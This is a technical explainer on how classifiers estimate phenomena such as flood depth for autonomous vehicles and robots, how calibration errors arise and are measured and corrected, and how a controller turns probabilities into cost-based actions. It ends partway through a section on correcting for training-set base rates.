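# Classifiers that read the environment for autonomous machines, and how their errors affect safety

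## What does a classifier tell the controller of an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine is a vehicle, aircraft or robot that chooses its own actions with little or no human help while it runs. To choose well, it needs facts about its surroundings that no onboard instrument measures directly, such as the depth of water on a road or the grip of the ground ahead. Such a feature, which the machine must infer, is a *phenomenon*. The usual tool for inferring it is a *classifier*, a program trained on examples to map sensor data to one value from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each value. These probabilities sum to one and form the *predicted distribution*. The *controller* is the part of the machine that chooses its actions, and it includes what engineers call the planner.

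The controller usually has no information about the phenomenon except what the classifier provides. If the predicted distribution is wrong, the controller can work exactly as designed and still drive a car into a flood.

### One pass through the machine

Each pass begins with the sensors. A camera records light, a lidar times the reflections of laser pulses, and a radar does much the same with radio waves. The classifier turns these recordings into a predicted distribution. The controller then picks an action, and the brakes or the steering carry it out. Engineers call this cycle a *closed loop* because each action affects where the machine ends up, and therefore what its sensors record next.

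*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) models the loop in discrete time steps. In simplified form, with $s_t$ for the true state of the machine at step $t$ and $e$ for the conditions around it:

$$r_t \sim \rho_e(s_t), \qquad y_t = h(r_t), \qquad a_t = g(y_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The sensor produces a reading $r_t$, the perception network $h$ turns the reading into a perceived state $y_t$, the controller $g$ turns that into an action $a_t$, and the dynamics $f$ determine the machine's next state. The sign $\sim$ means that the reading is partly random, so the same spot can yield a sharp image one moment and a glare-streaked one the next. The controller chooses the action from the perceived state $y_t$, without access to the true state $s_t$, on which the action's result depends.

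A change to the controller can alter how often perception fails, even when the perception software stays the same. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) includes a simulation in which a robot's planner weighs the cost of the route so far against the estimated cost of the rest. Multiplying the weight on the rest of the route by ten led the robot to different places and raised misdetections from 54% to 64%, but collisions fell from 14% to 2%. An error rate measured on one set of drives therefore depends partly on how the machine was driven.

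### Why no sensor reads off the depth of water

A lidar measures the distance to whatever returns its pulse, and distant standing water returns very little of it. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) collected *FRED*, a dataset of flooded roads, by driving a Renault Zoe fitted with sensors up to the water at five sites, most of them after a major flood around Brisbane. They note that lidar often returns no reliable points across most of a water surface.

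Standing water therefore leaves a hole in the lidar data. *Detecting Puddles and Standing Water* (Kunz, Silver and colleagues, 2020), a patent application by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how to estimate the water's depth from that hole. The car's computer checks its map, and if the map has road surface where the lidar returns are missing, water probably covers it. The computer then subtracts the lowest mapped height between the water's edges from the mapped height of the road at the edge. The estimate depends on the map's accuracy, so where a flood has scoured away part of the road, the water will be deeper than estimated. The patent application is a proposal, and Waymo's cars may or may not work this way.

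Kunz and colleagues list other evidence that could raise confidence that a surface is water. Wind and vibration keep water moving, which shifts the frequency of radar echoes. At close range (they give 10 metres as an example), lidar pulses bounce off the water onto an object such as a tree and return by the same path. The data then show an upside-down tree below the road, which the computer can match against the camera image. A car at 40 mph covers 10 metres in little more than half a second and cannot stop in that distance, so at that speed this confirmation would come too late.

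A camera can see through the surface of water, but light bends where water meets air, so the bottom looks nearer than it is. *Water Hazard Depth Estimation for Safe Navigation of Intelligent Vehicles* (Rozsa, Golarits and Sziranyi, 2021) corrects for this with Snell's law, $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the refractive indices of air and water, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the light ray's angles from the vertical in each. The depth estimates were off by 2.15 cm on average, though most of the measured points were less than 10 cm deep. The camera gets a proper view of the bottom only at angles up to about 45 to 60 degrees from the vertical, which limits a camera two metres above the road to water at most three and a half metres ahead.

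Rozsa and colleagues suggest using a separate camera to detect distant water. They also point out that if a machine detects water without knowing its depth, the controller has reason to slow down but no basis for choosing how much. At the distance where a fast car must decide, the evidence is indirect and fits several depths, which is a good reason to have the classifier output probabilities.

### The same problem on other machines

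| Machine | Phenomenon | Possible values | Action that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Standing water | Dry, shallow, deep | Continue, slow or stop |
| Driverless car | Visibility | Clear, reduced, none | Keep speed, slow, or stop |
| Off-road robot | Terrain, as a rough guide to grip | Smooth, rough, muddy or bumpy, forbidden | Choice of route and speed |
| Taxiing aircraft | Offset from the taxiway centreline | Five bands of sideways distance | Steering angle |

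The value lists for water and visibility are illustrative. The terrain classes come from GA-Nav, an off-road classifier that Malone and colleagues tried on their flooded roads. GA-Nav also has classes for obstacles and background. The offset bands come from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which studies an aircraft that steers by camera. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing required such a system to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

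The choice of classes in these lists limits what the controller can learn. GA-Nav classifies water as forbidden terrain, so a robot that relies on it can't tell a puddle from a river. Depth and offset are continuous, but engineers have divided them into bands. The right boundaries depend on the machine, since water that stalls a small car may be shallow for a truck.

Visibility is awkward to classify because the fog that a classifier should report also degrades the images it works from. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, another driverless-car company, met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that even identifying all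 the environmental factors that influence perception can be a complex problem.

### A car approaches water

The following discussion uses one invented example. A driverless car is travelling at 40 mph towards what may be water across its lane. The classifier can classify what is ahead as dry road, shallow water or deep water. The car can drive over dry road or through shallow water, but not through deep water. The controller can continue, slow or stop.

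In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes current driving perception as largely blind to standing water and unable to estimate its depth. The claim of blindness looks overstated for at least this fleet, though the claim about depth may well be right.

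The classifier's output can take several forms. The simplest is a label, the single most probable value. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) assumes a controller that takes this label as ground truth. Such a controller, if it receives only "shallow", will act the same whether "deep" was very unlikely or almost as probable. The full predicted distribution preserves that difference. Designers can also have the classifier output a *prediction set*, a list of values built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. For murky water at dusk, the set might contain both "shallow" and "deep".

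### Missed detections and false alarms

A *missed detection* occurs when the water is deep but the classifier reports dry road or shallow water. A *false alarm* occurs when the classifier reports deep water but the road is dry or the water is shallow. Engineers count these errors in a *confusion matrix*, a table that shows how often the classifier reports each value for each true value. With three values, the table has nine cells: three for correct reports, two for missed detections, two for false alarms, and two for confusions between dry and shallow. The road is passable whether it is dry or covered in shallow water, but a car that enters shallow water at full speed may still lose its grip.

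A missed detection is dangerous because the car may lose control or stall in the flood. A miss is more likely when the water is farther away. One network that Malone and colleagues trained outlined the water well at close range but missed most of it at a moderate distance, where a driver would still have had room to brake.

False alarms can also hurt people, mainly those in vehicles behind. The networks in the same tests mistook shadows and uneven patches of road for water, and Malone and colleagues warn that such errors lead to phantom braking. NHTSA is investigating Daimler trucks whose automatic emergency brakes allegedly reacted to misidentified objects. Its file lists 347 incidents, with 24 under crashes or fires and one under fatalities. These are reports, and needless braking may not have caused all of them. The evidence on Zoox is stronger. According to the company's chronology for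 NHTSA, one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. In the cases NHTSA examined, Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries.

By contrast, NHTSA investigators identified no collisions in their inquiry into phantom braking by Teslas, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* (2026). The typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. The harm probably depends on how hard the vehicle brakes and how closely others follow. For the car in the example, slowing on a false alarm would do little harm, but a full stop in fast traffic would risk a rear-end crash. NHTSA included false-activation tests in its rule on automatic emergency braking for light vehicles to address this risk.

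A stopped car can cause problems even when nobody is close behind it. During heavy rain in November 2026, Waymo cars blocked junctions on flooded San Francisco streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) said it was unclear whether the cars could not go on or their software was keeping them stopped. L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company suspended its Bay Area service on 23 November because more storms were forecast. Suspending service in this way tightens the machine's *operating limits*, the places, speeds and weather in which it may run. The industry calls these limits the operational design domain.

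### Four places where things can go wrong

If the car in the example ends up in deep water, the fault may be in the sensor, the classifier's label, the classifier's stated probability or the controller's response, and each needs a different fix.

The sensor may not capture enough information to classify the scene. Spray on the lens, fog or distance can make deep and shallow water look the same in an image, and no classifier can then tell them apart from that image. Some machines have a *monitor*, a component that checks during the drive whether another component is still reliable. If the camera fails the check, the car can switch to a *fallback*, a safer behaviour such as stopping or handing over to a person.

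A classifier can choose the wrong label even when the input data are good enough. For example, it might rank "shallow water" highest for an image of a flooded underpass. One common reason is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data engineers used to train or calibrate the classifier and the data it receives in use. A classifier trained on photographs of puddles has had little chance to learn what a flooded underpass looks like.

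A wrong probability is harder to spot than a wrong label, because the label can still be correct when the probability is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels many stretches of water shallow and gives each a 10% probability of being deep. If the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about one in ten of those stretches should be deep. If far more are deep, "shallow" may still be the best single guess every time, but a controller that relies on the 10% is taking a larger risk than its designers allowed for. Detecting this error requires counting outcomes over many trips.

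Finally, the controller may respond badly to accurate information. For example, the classifier may correctly assign a high probability to deep water, but the controller slows the car when it should stop it.

Even the company that holds the logs can find it difficult to tell these faults apart after the event. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. Wrong priorities are a fault in the controller, which a better classifier would not fix, whereas a failure to recognise the zone points to the sensor or the classifier.

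## How are the probabilities produced, and when can they be believed?

The classifier in a car like the one in the example is usually a *neural network*, a program that passes sensor data through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its last layer produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each value on the list. The scores can be any numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into the predicted distribution. The formula does not ensure that the distribution is calibrated.

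### From scores to probabilities

The formula is the *softmax*. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ possible values, the probability of value $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every term positive, and dividing each term by the total makes them sum to one. Suppose the network gives an image of the road ahead scores of 2 for dry, 4 for shallow water and 1 for deep water. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^4 \approx 54.60$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each by the total gives 11.4% for dry, 84.4% for shallow and 4.2% for deep.

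The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 102, 104 and 101 would give the same distribution. It also divides the whole 100% among the listed values, so an image of wet cement still gets percentages for dry, shallow and deep. A high probability for shallow water therefore shows only that it scored well above dry and deep, and the training data may not have included a similar scene.

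### How training shapes the scores

During training, a program compares each predicted distribution with the true value and computes a penalty. The usual penalty is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true value. For the image above, the penalty is $-\ln 0.844 \approx 0.17$ if the water is shallow and $-\ln 0.042 \approx 3.17$ if it is deep. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty.

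In principle, this logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when the network's probabilities are truthful. Suppose the network can't tell apart a large batch of images, 10% of which show deep water, and dry and shallow count as a single value. The average penalty is 0.325 if the network gives deep water 10% every time, 0.409 if it gives 2%, and 0.441 if it gives 30%. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is another. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) points out that the Brier penalty for a confident failure never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

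The argument depends on averages over many similar cases, but each training image has one label, and a large network can fit the images one by one. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower the penalty by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation of overconfidence. The network still makes mistakes on new images, and it now assigns higher probabilities to its wrong answers.

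Guo and colleagues studied a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test images got worse while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the version with the fewest errors would have got worse probabilities than an earlier version gave.

### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

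Let $\hat{Y}$ be the label that the classifier ranks first, $\hat{P}$ the probability it gives to that label, and $Y$ the true value. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its labels are right, so that 80% of the labels with a stated probability of 80% are correct. Engineers can only estimate this from finite data, because few cases share exactly the same probability. They sort the cases into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compare each bin's average stated probability with the fraction of its labels that were right. A *reliability diagram* plots that fraction against the average stated probability. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it.

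The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ cases fall into bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction of them that the classifier labels correctly, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average stated probability. The ECE is the average gap between $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$, with each bin weighted by its number of cases.

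Guo and colleagues compared the ECE of networks that classified images and documents, using 15 bins. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, an older five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network labelled more images correctly, but its ECE was 16.53%. Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Larger size and two training practices that had become common by then were associated with worse calibration, but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that they caused it.

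These results are out of date. Zollo and Zemel cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) for the later finding that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated and easier to correct. Greater accuracy therefore no longer generally means worse calibration, although an accurate network can still become poorly calibrated under new conditions.

### Correcting the probabilities after training

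The correction that did best on images in the 2017 tests, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled data kept out of training. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 concentrates them on the highest-scoring class. With $T = 2$, the invented scores become 1, 2 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 23.1% dry, 62.9% shallow and 14.0% deep.

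Shallow water still ranks first, because dividing numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change their order, and neither does the softmax. The classifier's accuracy therefore stays the same. The correction doesn't help a controller that reads only the label, but one that reads the probabilities might well slow down at 14% where it would have carried on at 4%.

For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with about ten thousand parameters, instead raised it to 25.49% because it overfitted the small calibration set.

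Recent work also uses two other corrections, *Platt scaling* and *isotonic regression*. Platt scaling passes a score through an S-shaped curve with an adjustable slope and offset. Isotonic regression replaces stated probabilities with observed frequencies, using a step function that never decreases. It can raise the probabilities in one range without changing the others, if that range contains enough cases. When there are several possible labels, engineers usually correct each label's probability separately and then rescale the results to sum to one, which can change the top-ranked label.

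### A thousand approaches to water

Suppose a fleet's engineers have records of 100,000 approaches to possible water. All the figures for this fleet are invented. For 1,000 of the approaches, the classifier gave a 2% chance of impassable water, so about 20 should have proved impassable. In fact 100 did, which is 10%. The gap is 8 percentage points, but the group makes up only a hundredth of the records, so it adds

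$$\frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} \times 0.08 = 0.0008$$

to the ECE. If every other probability were perfect, the whole ECE would be 0.08%. That is lower than any value Guo and colleagues reported for any network, before or after correction. Yet floods in this group are five times as common as the classifier states, and a controller that acts on the 2% accepts five times the intended risk.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin. It would reveal the 8-point gap only if the group had a bin to itself. With 15 bins of equal width, every stated chance below 6.7% falls into the lowest bin. If that bin also holds 90,000 approaches with a stated and true chance of 0.1%, its average stated chance is 0.12% and its observed frequency is 0.21%, a difference few engineers would investigate.

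Narrower bins help, but they need a lot of data. In a test of only 1,000 approaches, the group would have about ten members, and one of them would probably be impassable. Even if the 2% were accurate, about 18% of such tests would include at least one impassable member, so the engineers would have little reason to suspect an error.

Temperature scaling wouldn't help here. For a classifier with two values, passable and impassable, a temperature $T$ of about 1.77 raises the wrong 2% to the correct 10%, but it also raises an accurate 0.1% to 2%. Because there are far more accurate cases, the best-fitting temperature would probably stay close to 1 and leave the thousand approaches almost unchanged.

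Measured data can show the same pattern. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predicted whether highway vehicles were about to change lanes. Before correction, one of their models had an ECE of 5.6%, which they considered fairly small. But when it predicted a 20% to 40% chance of a lane change, lane changes happened much more often.

### Calibration for each value and each decision

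The definition of calibration given above covers only the top-ranked label. In the car example, deep water may rank second or third when its probability should make the car slow down, and a check on the top label doesn't test that probability. *Class-wise calibration* covers every label. It requires that, among the cases where the classifier gives any value $k$ a probability $\beta$, that value is the true one in a fraction $\beta$ of them.

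A related problem affects classifiers that label every pixel of an image, because some classes cover far more pixels than others. *DA-Cal* (2026), which tests such classifiers on driving scenes, therefore computes its calibration measures with the classes balanced. Otherwise, a class that fills most of the image could hide poor calibration on a small patch of water.

The strictest standard, *distribution calibration*, applies to the full set of probabilities. Among all cases given 10% dry, 80% shallow and 10% deep, the three values must occur in those proportions. This is hard to check because each possible distribution needs enough cases of its own. If probabilities come in steps of 10 points, three values allow 66 distributions and ten values allow 92,378.

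Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a standard that asks for less. They reason that an error in the probabilities matters only if it can affect a choice between actions. Let $\ell(y, a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ when the true value is $y$, and let $\delta$ be the rule that picks an action from the predicted distribution $\hat{p}$. *Decision calibration* requires

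$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))\big]$$

$\hat{Y}$ on the left is drawn at random from the predicted distribution, and $Y$ on the right is the true value. The left side is therefore the average cost that designers would calculate in advance from the classifier's probabilities, and the right side is the average cost the fleet would actually incur. The two must be equal for every table of costs with a given number of actions, such as the car's three.

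If the probabilities are calibrated for the decisions the controller makes, designers can trust their estimate of the total loss. Picking the action with the lowest expected loss also does at least as well as following a rule built for a different loss table. Zhao and colleagues prove that weaker standards of calibration are special cases of this one. Calibrating only the top label is enough for a system that can only name a label or decline to answer, but it may not be enough for a car that must choose whether to continue, slow or stop.

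One correction method groups the predicted distributions by the action they lead to. It searches for the grouping in which the average prediction differs most from the observed outcomes, shifts the predictions to close the gap, and repeats. It was tested on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, with three possible actions and 500 random tables giving the loss from each action in each category. After about five rounds, the calculated losses were closer to the real ones than with an established method, but the real losses fell only slightly. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the benefit shrank as the number of categories rose to 1,000.

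None of these tests involved driving, and two of the method's assumptions do not suit roads well. The method assumes that the loss from an action is fixed once the true value is known, but the loss from stopping also depends on the traffic behind. It also allows a tolerance, because perfect agreement is out of reach, and applies it to an average over all cases. In the invented fleet, the thousand misjudged approaches would shift that average by about 0.001, so a designer who accepted a tolerance of 0.01 would miss them, just as with the ECE. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not cover individual decisions.

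Another objection to decision calibration is computing time. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs a manageable amount of data. The difficulty comes from large numbers of possible values, so it is probably minor for a classifier with only three.

### Doubt about the probabilities themselves

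A classifier may give deep water a probability of 10% because it trained on many similar scenes, a tenth of which contained deep water. It may also give deep water 10% in a scene unlike anything in its training data, only because the scores came out that way. The softmax output is the same in both cases, but the second 10% deserves much less trust. Engineers have two main ways to express this difference.

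An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The group's prediction is the average of the networks' predicted distributions, and the spread shows how much those distributions differ. Suppose five networks give deep water probabilities of 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11% in one scene, and 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40% in another (invented numbers). Both averages are 10%, but in the second scene a cautious controller could slow down until the spread narrows. Running five networks takes five times the computation of running one. The networks also learn from the same data, so they can all give similar but wrong predictions.

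*Monte Carlo dropout* is a related method that needs less computation. It runs a single network several times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and treats variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

An *evidential network* expresses its doubt in one run. In place of a softmax, it produces an amount of evidence $e_k$, zero or more, for each of the $K$ values. The probabilities and an overall uncertainty $u$ follow from these:

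$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = e_1 + \dots + e_K + K$$

If the network has no evidence for dry, shallow or deep, each gets a probability of one third and $u$ is 1. If it has 100 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still one third, but $u$ drops to about 0.01. In the second case the network has plenty of evidence, but it is evenly divided, so more images of the same kind would hardly help.

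The weakness is that the network also has to learn how much evidence to output, and training labels contain only the true value, not the right amount of evidence. The network may therefore output strong evidence for a scene unlike any in its training data. Its $u$ needs to be checked against outcomes as much as its probabilities do.

Good calibration also does not ensure that a network is uncertain about the predictions it gets wrong, because calibration only requires the probabilities to be right on average. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that label images pixel by pixel and refer uncertain pixels for review, which requires high uncertainty on the mislabelled pixels. After temperature scaling, a dropout network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.8%, and the scaling did not improve the choice of pixels to refer.

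### Measurements on driving data

Kılınç and colleagues give the most detailed figures on corrections for a driving task, though their models read vehicle positions and speeds instead of camera images. The data come from highD, which contains about 45,000 km of vehicle tracks filmed by drone above highways in sunny daylight. They compared two models that predict a lane change within the next four seconds. One fits bell-shaped curves to the measurements, and the other combines many small decision trees.

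Isotonic regression worked best for both models. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the bell-curve model from 9.3% to 3.6% and that of the tree model from 5.6% to 2.2%. Two alternatives also helped, but less. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the bell-curve model and rose by 0.6 points for the tree model. Kılınç and colleagues also cite a driving prediction model by Ozkan and colleagues, in which temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 4.3% to 3.8%.

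These gains may not carry over fully to a real highway. Kılınç and colleagues trained the tree model on equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping moments, but lane-keeping is far more common on the road. If the calibration data had the same even balance, the corrected probabilities would overstate how likely lane changes are in ordinary traffic. A flood classifier would have the same problem if its developers added extra flood images to the calibration set.

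*Cityscapes*, a collection of street scenes from European cities, is a common test for classifiers that use cameras. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports ECEs of 4.4% to 6.3% on it for three methods of labelling pixels, before any correction. These values are close to those of many image classifiers from 2017, so careful engineers would still want to correct the probabilities.

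Object detectors are harder to judge because they must find each object as well as name it. A detector's probabilities can be accurate for the objects it reports even when it misses others. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests by Kuzucu and colleagues on a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog. Isotonic regression improved the detectors' calibration, but fog still made them worse at locating objects. Better calibration can help a controller decide how far to trust a detection, but it doesn't recover objects the detector missed.

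Some researchers instead build calibration into training, with an extra penalty for misplaced confidence. The evidence so far favours correcting the probabilities after training. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression, one such correction, beat Cal-DETR, a detector trained for calibration, by more than 7 points on a version of the ECE for detectors. They tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), on three-dimensional detection for driving, also notes that well-tuned corrections can outperform training for calibration.

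### Robots that follow written instructions

Some newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack" and produces motor commands directly, with no separate classifier for phenomena. These models don't predict a distribution for something like grip or depth, so Zollo and Zemel measured how well a model's confidence predicts whether the whole task will succeed.

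In one study, the models chose each movement from a fixed list of options by softmax, and the average probability of the chosen options served as the confidence. This average is a stand-in for the probability that the task will succeed, because training rewards the model for matching the next movement and never compares its probabilities with the outcome of the task. Using the highest probability instead of the average cut UniVLA's mean expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.3% to 4.9%, but raised OpenVLA's from 17.0% to 25.1%.

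Zollo and Zemel tested four models, one of them also in compressed versions, on groups of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task group. Before the first movement, the ECE ranged from 4.6% to 38.1%. Models that usually succeeded were not always well calibrated. In one group, UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of trials but had an ECE of 16.2%. Only 2.8% of trials failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 points of the ECE, and the model was mostly underconfident. A robot with that fault would stop or ask for help more often than it needed to.

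Two lightweight corrections improved calibration. The first works like a small ensemble. Another program rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, and the robot averages its confidence across the rewordings but still acts on the original. This lowered the ECE for OpenVLA in all three task groups, in one of them from 8.8% to 5.3%, but made almost no difference for another model, MolmoAct. The second correction applies Platt scaling separately to each part of a movement, such as the wrist and the gripper, because their errors differ by up to a factor of two. It consistently worked better than a single correction for the whole arm and cut the ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

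Calibration also changed during a task, improving until about halfway as the robot gathered more views of the scene, then levelling off or getting worse. Confidence in the next action can be a poor guide to whether the task succeeds. For example, after a robot has knocked over a bottle, its next movement may still have a high probability even though the task has already failed.

Zollo and Zemel caution that their results come from simulated tasks much like those in training, and are not evidence that such robots are safe in use. The table lists the main before-and-after figures. The tasks and binning methods differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

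| Data | Correction | ECE before | ECE after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 110-layer network | Temperature scaling | 16.5% | 1.3% | Guo and colleagues |
| Highway vehicle tracks, bell-curve model | Isotonic regression | 9.3% | 3.6% | Kılınç and colleagues |
| Highway vehicle tracks, tree model | Isotonic regression | 5.6% | 2.2% | Kılınç and colleagues |
| Driving prediction by Ozkan and colleagues | Temperature scaling | 4.3% | 3.8% | Kılınç and colleagues |
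| Pixel labelling with dropout | Temperature scaling | 3.8% | 3.8% | *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* |
| Simulated robot arm, OpenVLA | Averaging over 20 wordings | 8.8% | 5.3% | Zollo and Zemel |
| Simulated robot arm, MolmoAct | Averaging over 20 wordings | 11.3% | 11.4% | Zollo and Zemel |

Isotonic regression has the best record on driving data, where it improved the probabilities from both the lane-change models and the detectors tested in artificial fog. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted label, but its benefit ranged from very large to none. None of these results are for classifiers that judge the depth of water on a road.

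## How should a controller act on a probability?

A controller needs a *decision rule*, a formula that turns the predicted distribution into an action, because even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't determine what a car should do. A 2% chance of deep water could justify continuing, slowing or stopping, depending on how bad each mistake would be.

We can compare the main rules using the example of the car approaching water. Dry road and shallow water count as passable, deep water counts as impassable, and $p$ is the probability that the road is impassable. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

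| Action | Cost if passable | Cost if impassable |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1000 |
| Slow | 2 | 300 |
| Stop | 10 | 0 |

Each column gives costs relative to the best action for that road, so an action with a cost of zero can still have drawbacks. Stopping on a passable road has a cost of 10 because it delays the passengers and risks a rear-end collision. Slowing before deep water still has a cost of 300 because the car may enter the water at a lower speed.

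### Acting on the most likely value

The simplest rule is to pick the most probable value, $\hat{k} = \arg\max_k p_k$, and take the best action for that value. This rule uses only the label, so calibration hardly matters as long as the right value ranks first.

The rule fails when one mistake is much worse than the other. If $p$ is 40%, "passable" is more likely, so the car continues, with an expected loss of $0.4 \times 1000 = 400$. The expected loss from stopping is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

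The result also depends on how engineers defined the list of values. Suppose the classifier gives 30% to dry, 30% to shallow and 40% to deep. Deep ranks first, so the car stops. If the engineers merge dry and shallow into a single value called "passable", that value ranks first with 60% and the car drives on, although the evidence is the same.

### Thresholds and expected cost

A threshold rule makes the car stop whenever $p$ reaches some level $t$. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best level for a choice between two actions. If $F$ is the extra cost of a false alarm and $M$ the extra cost of a miss, then

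$$t = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

For a car that can only continue or stop, $F$ is 10 and $M$ is 1000, so the threshold is 0.99%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. It is the default for two-valued classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, but the library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, says the default is probably not the best choice.

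With more than two actions, the general rule is to minimise expected cost. If $C(a, k)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the true value is $k$, the controller chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_k p_k \, C(a, k)$$

Elkan points out that this can mean acting as if the less likely value were true. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. For the car, the expected costs are:

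- Continue: $1000p$
- Slow: $2(1-p) + 300p = 2 + 298p$
- Stop: $10(1-p) = 10 - 10p$

Continuing has a lower expected loss than slowing when $1000p < 2 + 298p$, which means $p < 2/702$, or about 0.28%. Slowing has a lower expected loss than stopping when $2 + 298p < 10 - 10p$, which means $p < 8/308$, or about 2.6%. The car should continue below 0.28%, slow between 0.28% and 2.6%, and stop above 2.6%.

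Multiplying every cost by ten would leave these thresholds unchanged, so engineers need only the ratios between the costs. But the probabilities have to be accurate in absolute terms, and at these thresholds a difference of one or two percentage points can change the action.

In the invented fleet, the classifier gave a 2% chance of impassable water on 1,000 approaches where the true rate was 10%. At 2%, slowing has an expected loss of 7.96, against 9.8 for stopping and 20 for continuing, so the car slows. At the true rate, the expected loss is 31.8 for slowing and 9 for stopping. Over the 1,000 approaches, the classifier's error adds 22,800 units of expected loss, even though the controller applied its rule correctly every time.

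Not every error of this size does harm. If the classifier had stated 4% and the truth were 20%, the car would have stopped in either case. Small errors near a threshold do little harm, because the two actions have almost the same expected loss there. If the classifier states 2.5% and the true rate is 2.7%, the car takes the wrong action, but this adds only about 0.3 to the expected loss per approach.

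Elkan also gives a correction for probabilities that are too high because developers added extra flood images to the training data. It is easiest to write in odds. If $b$ is the share of impassable roads in the training data and $b'$ the share in use, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{b'}{1-b'}$$

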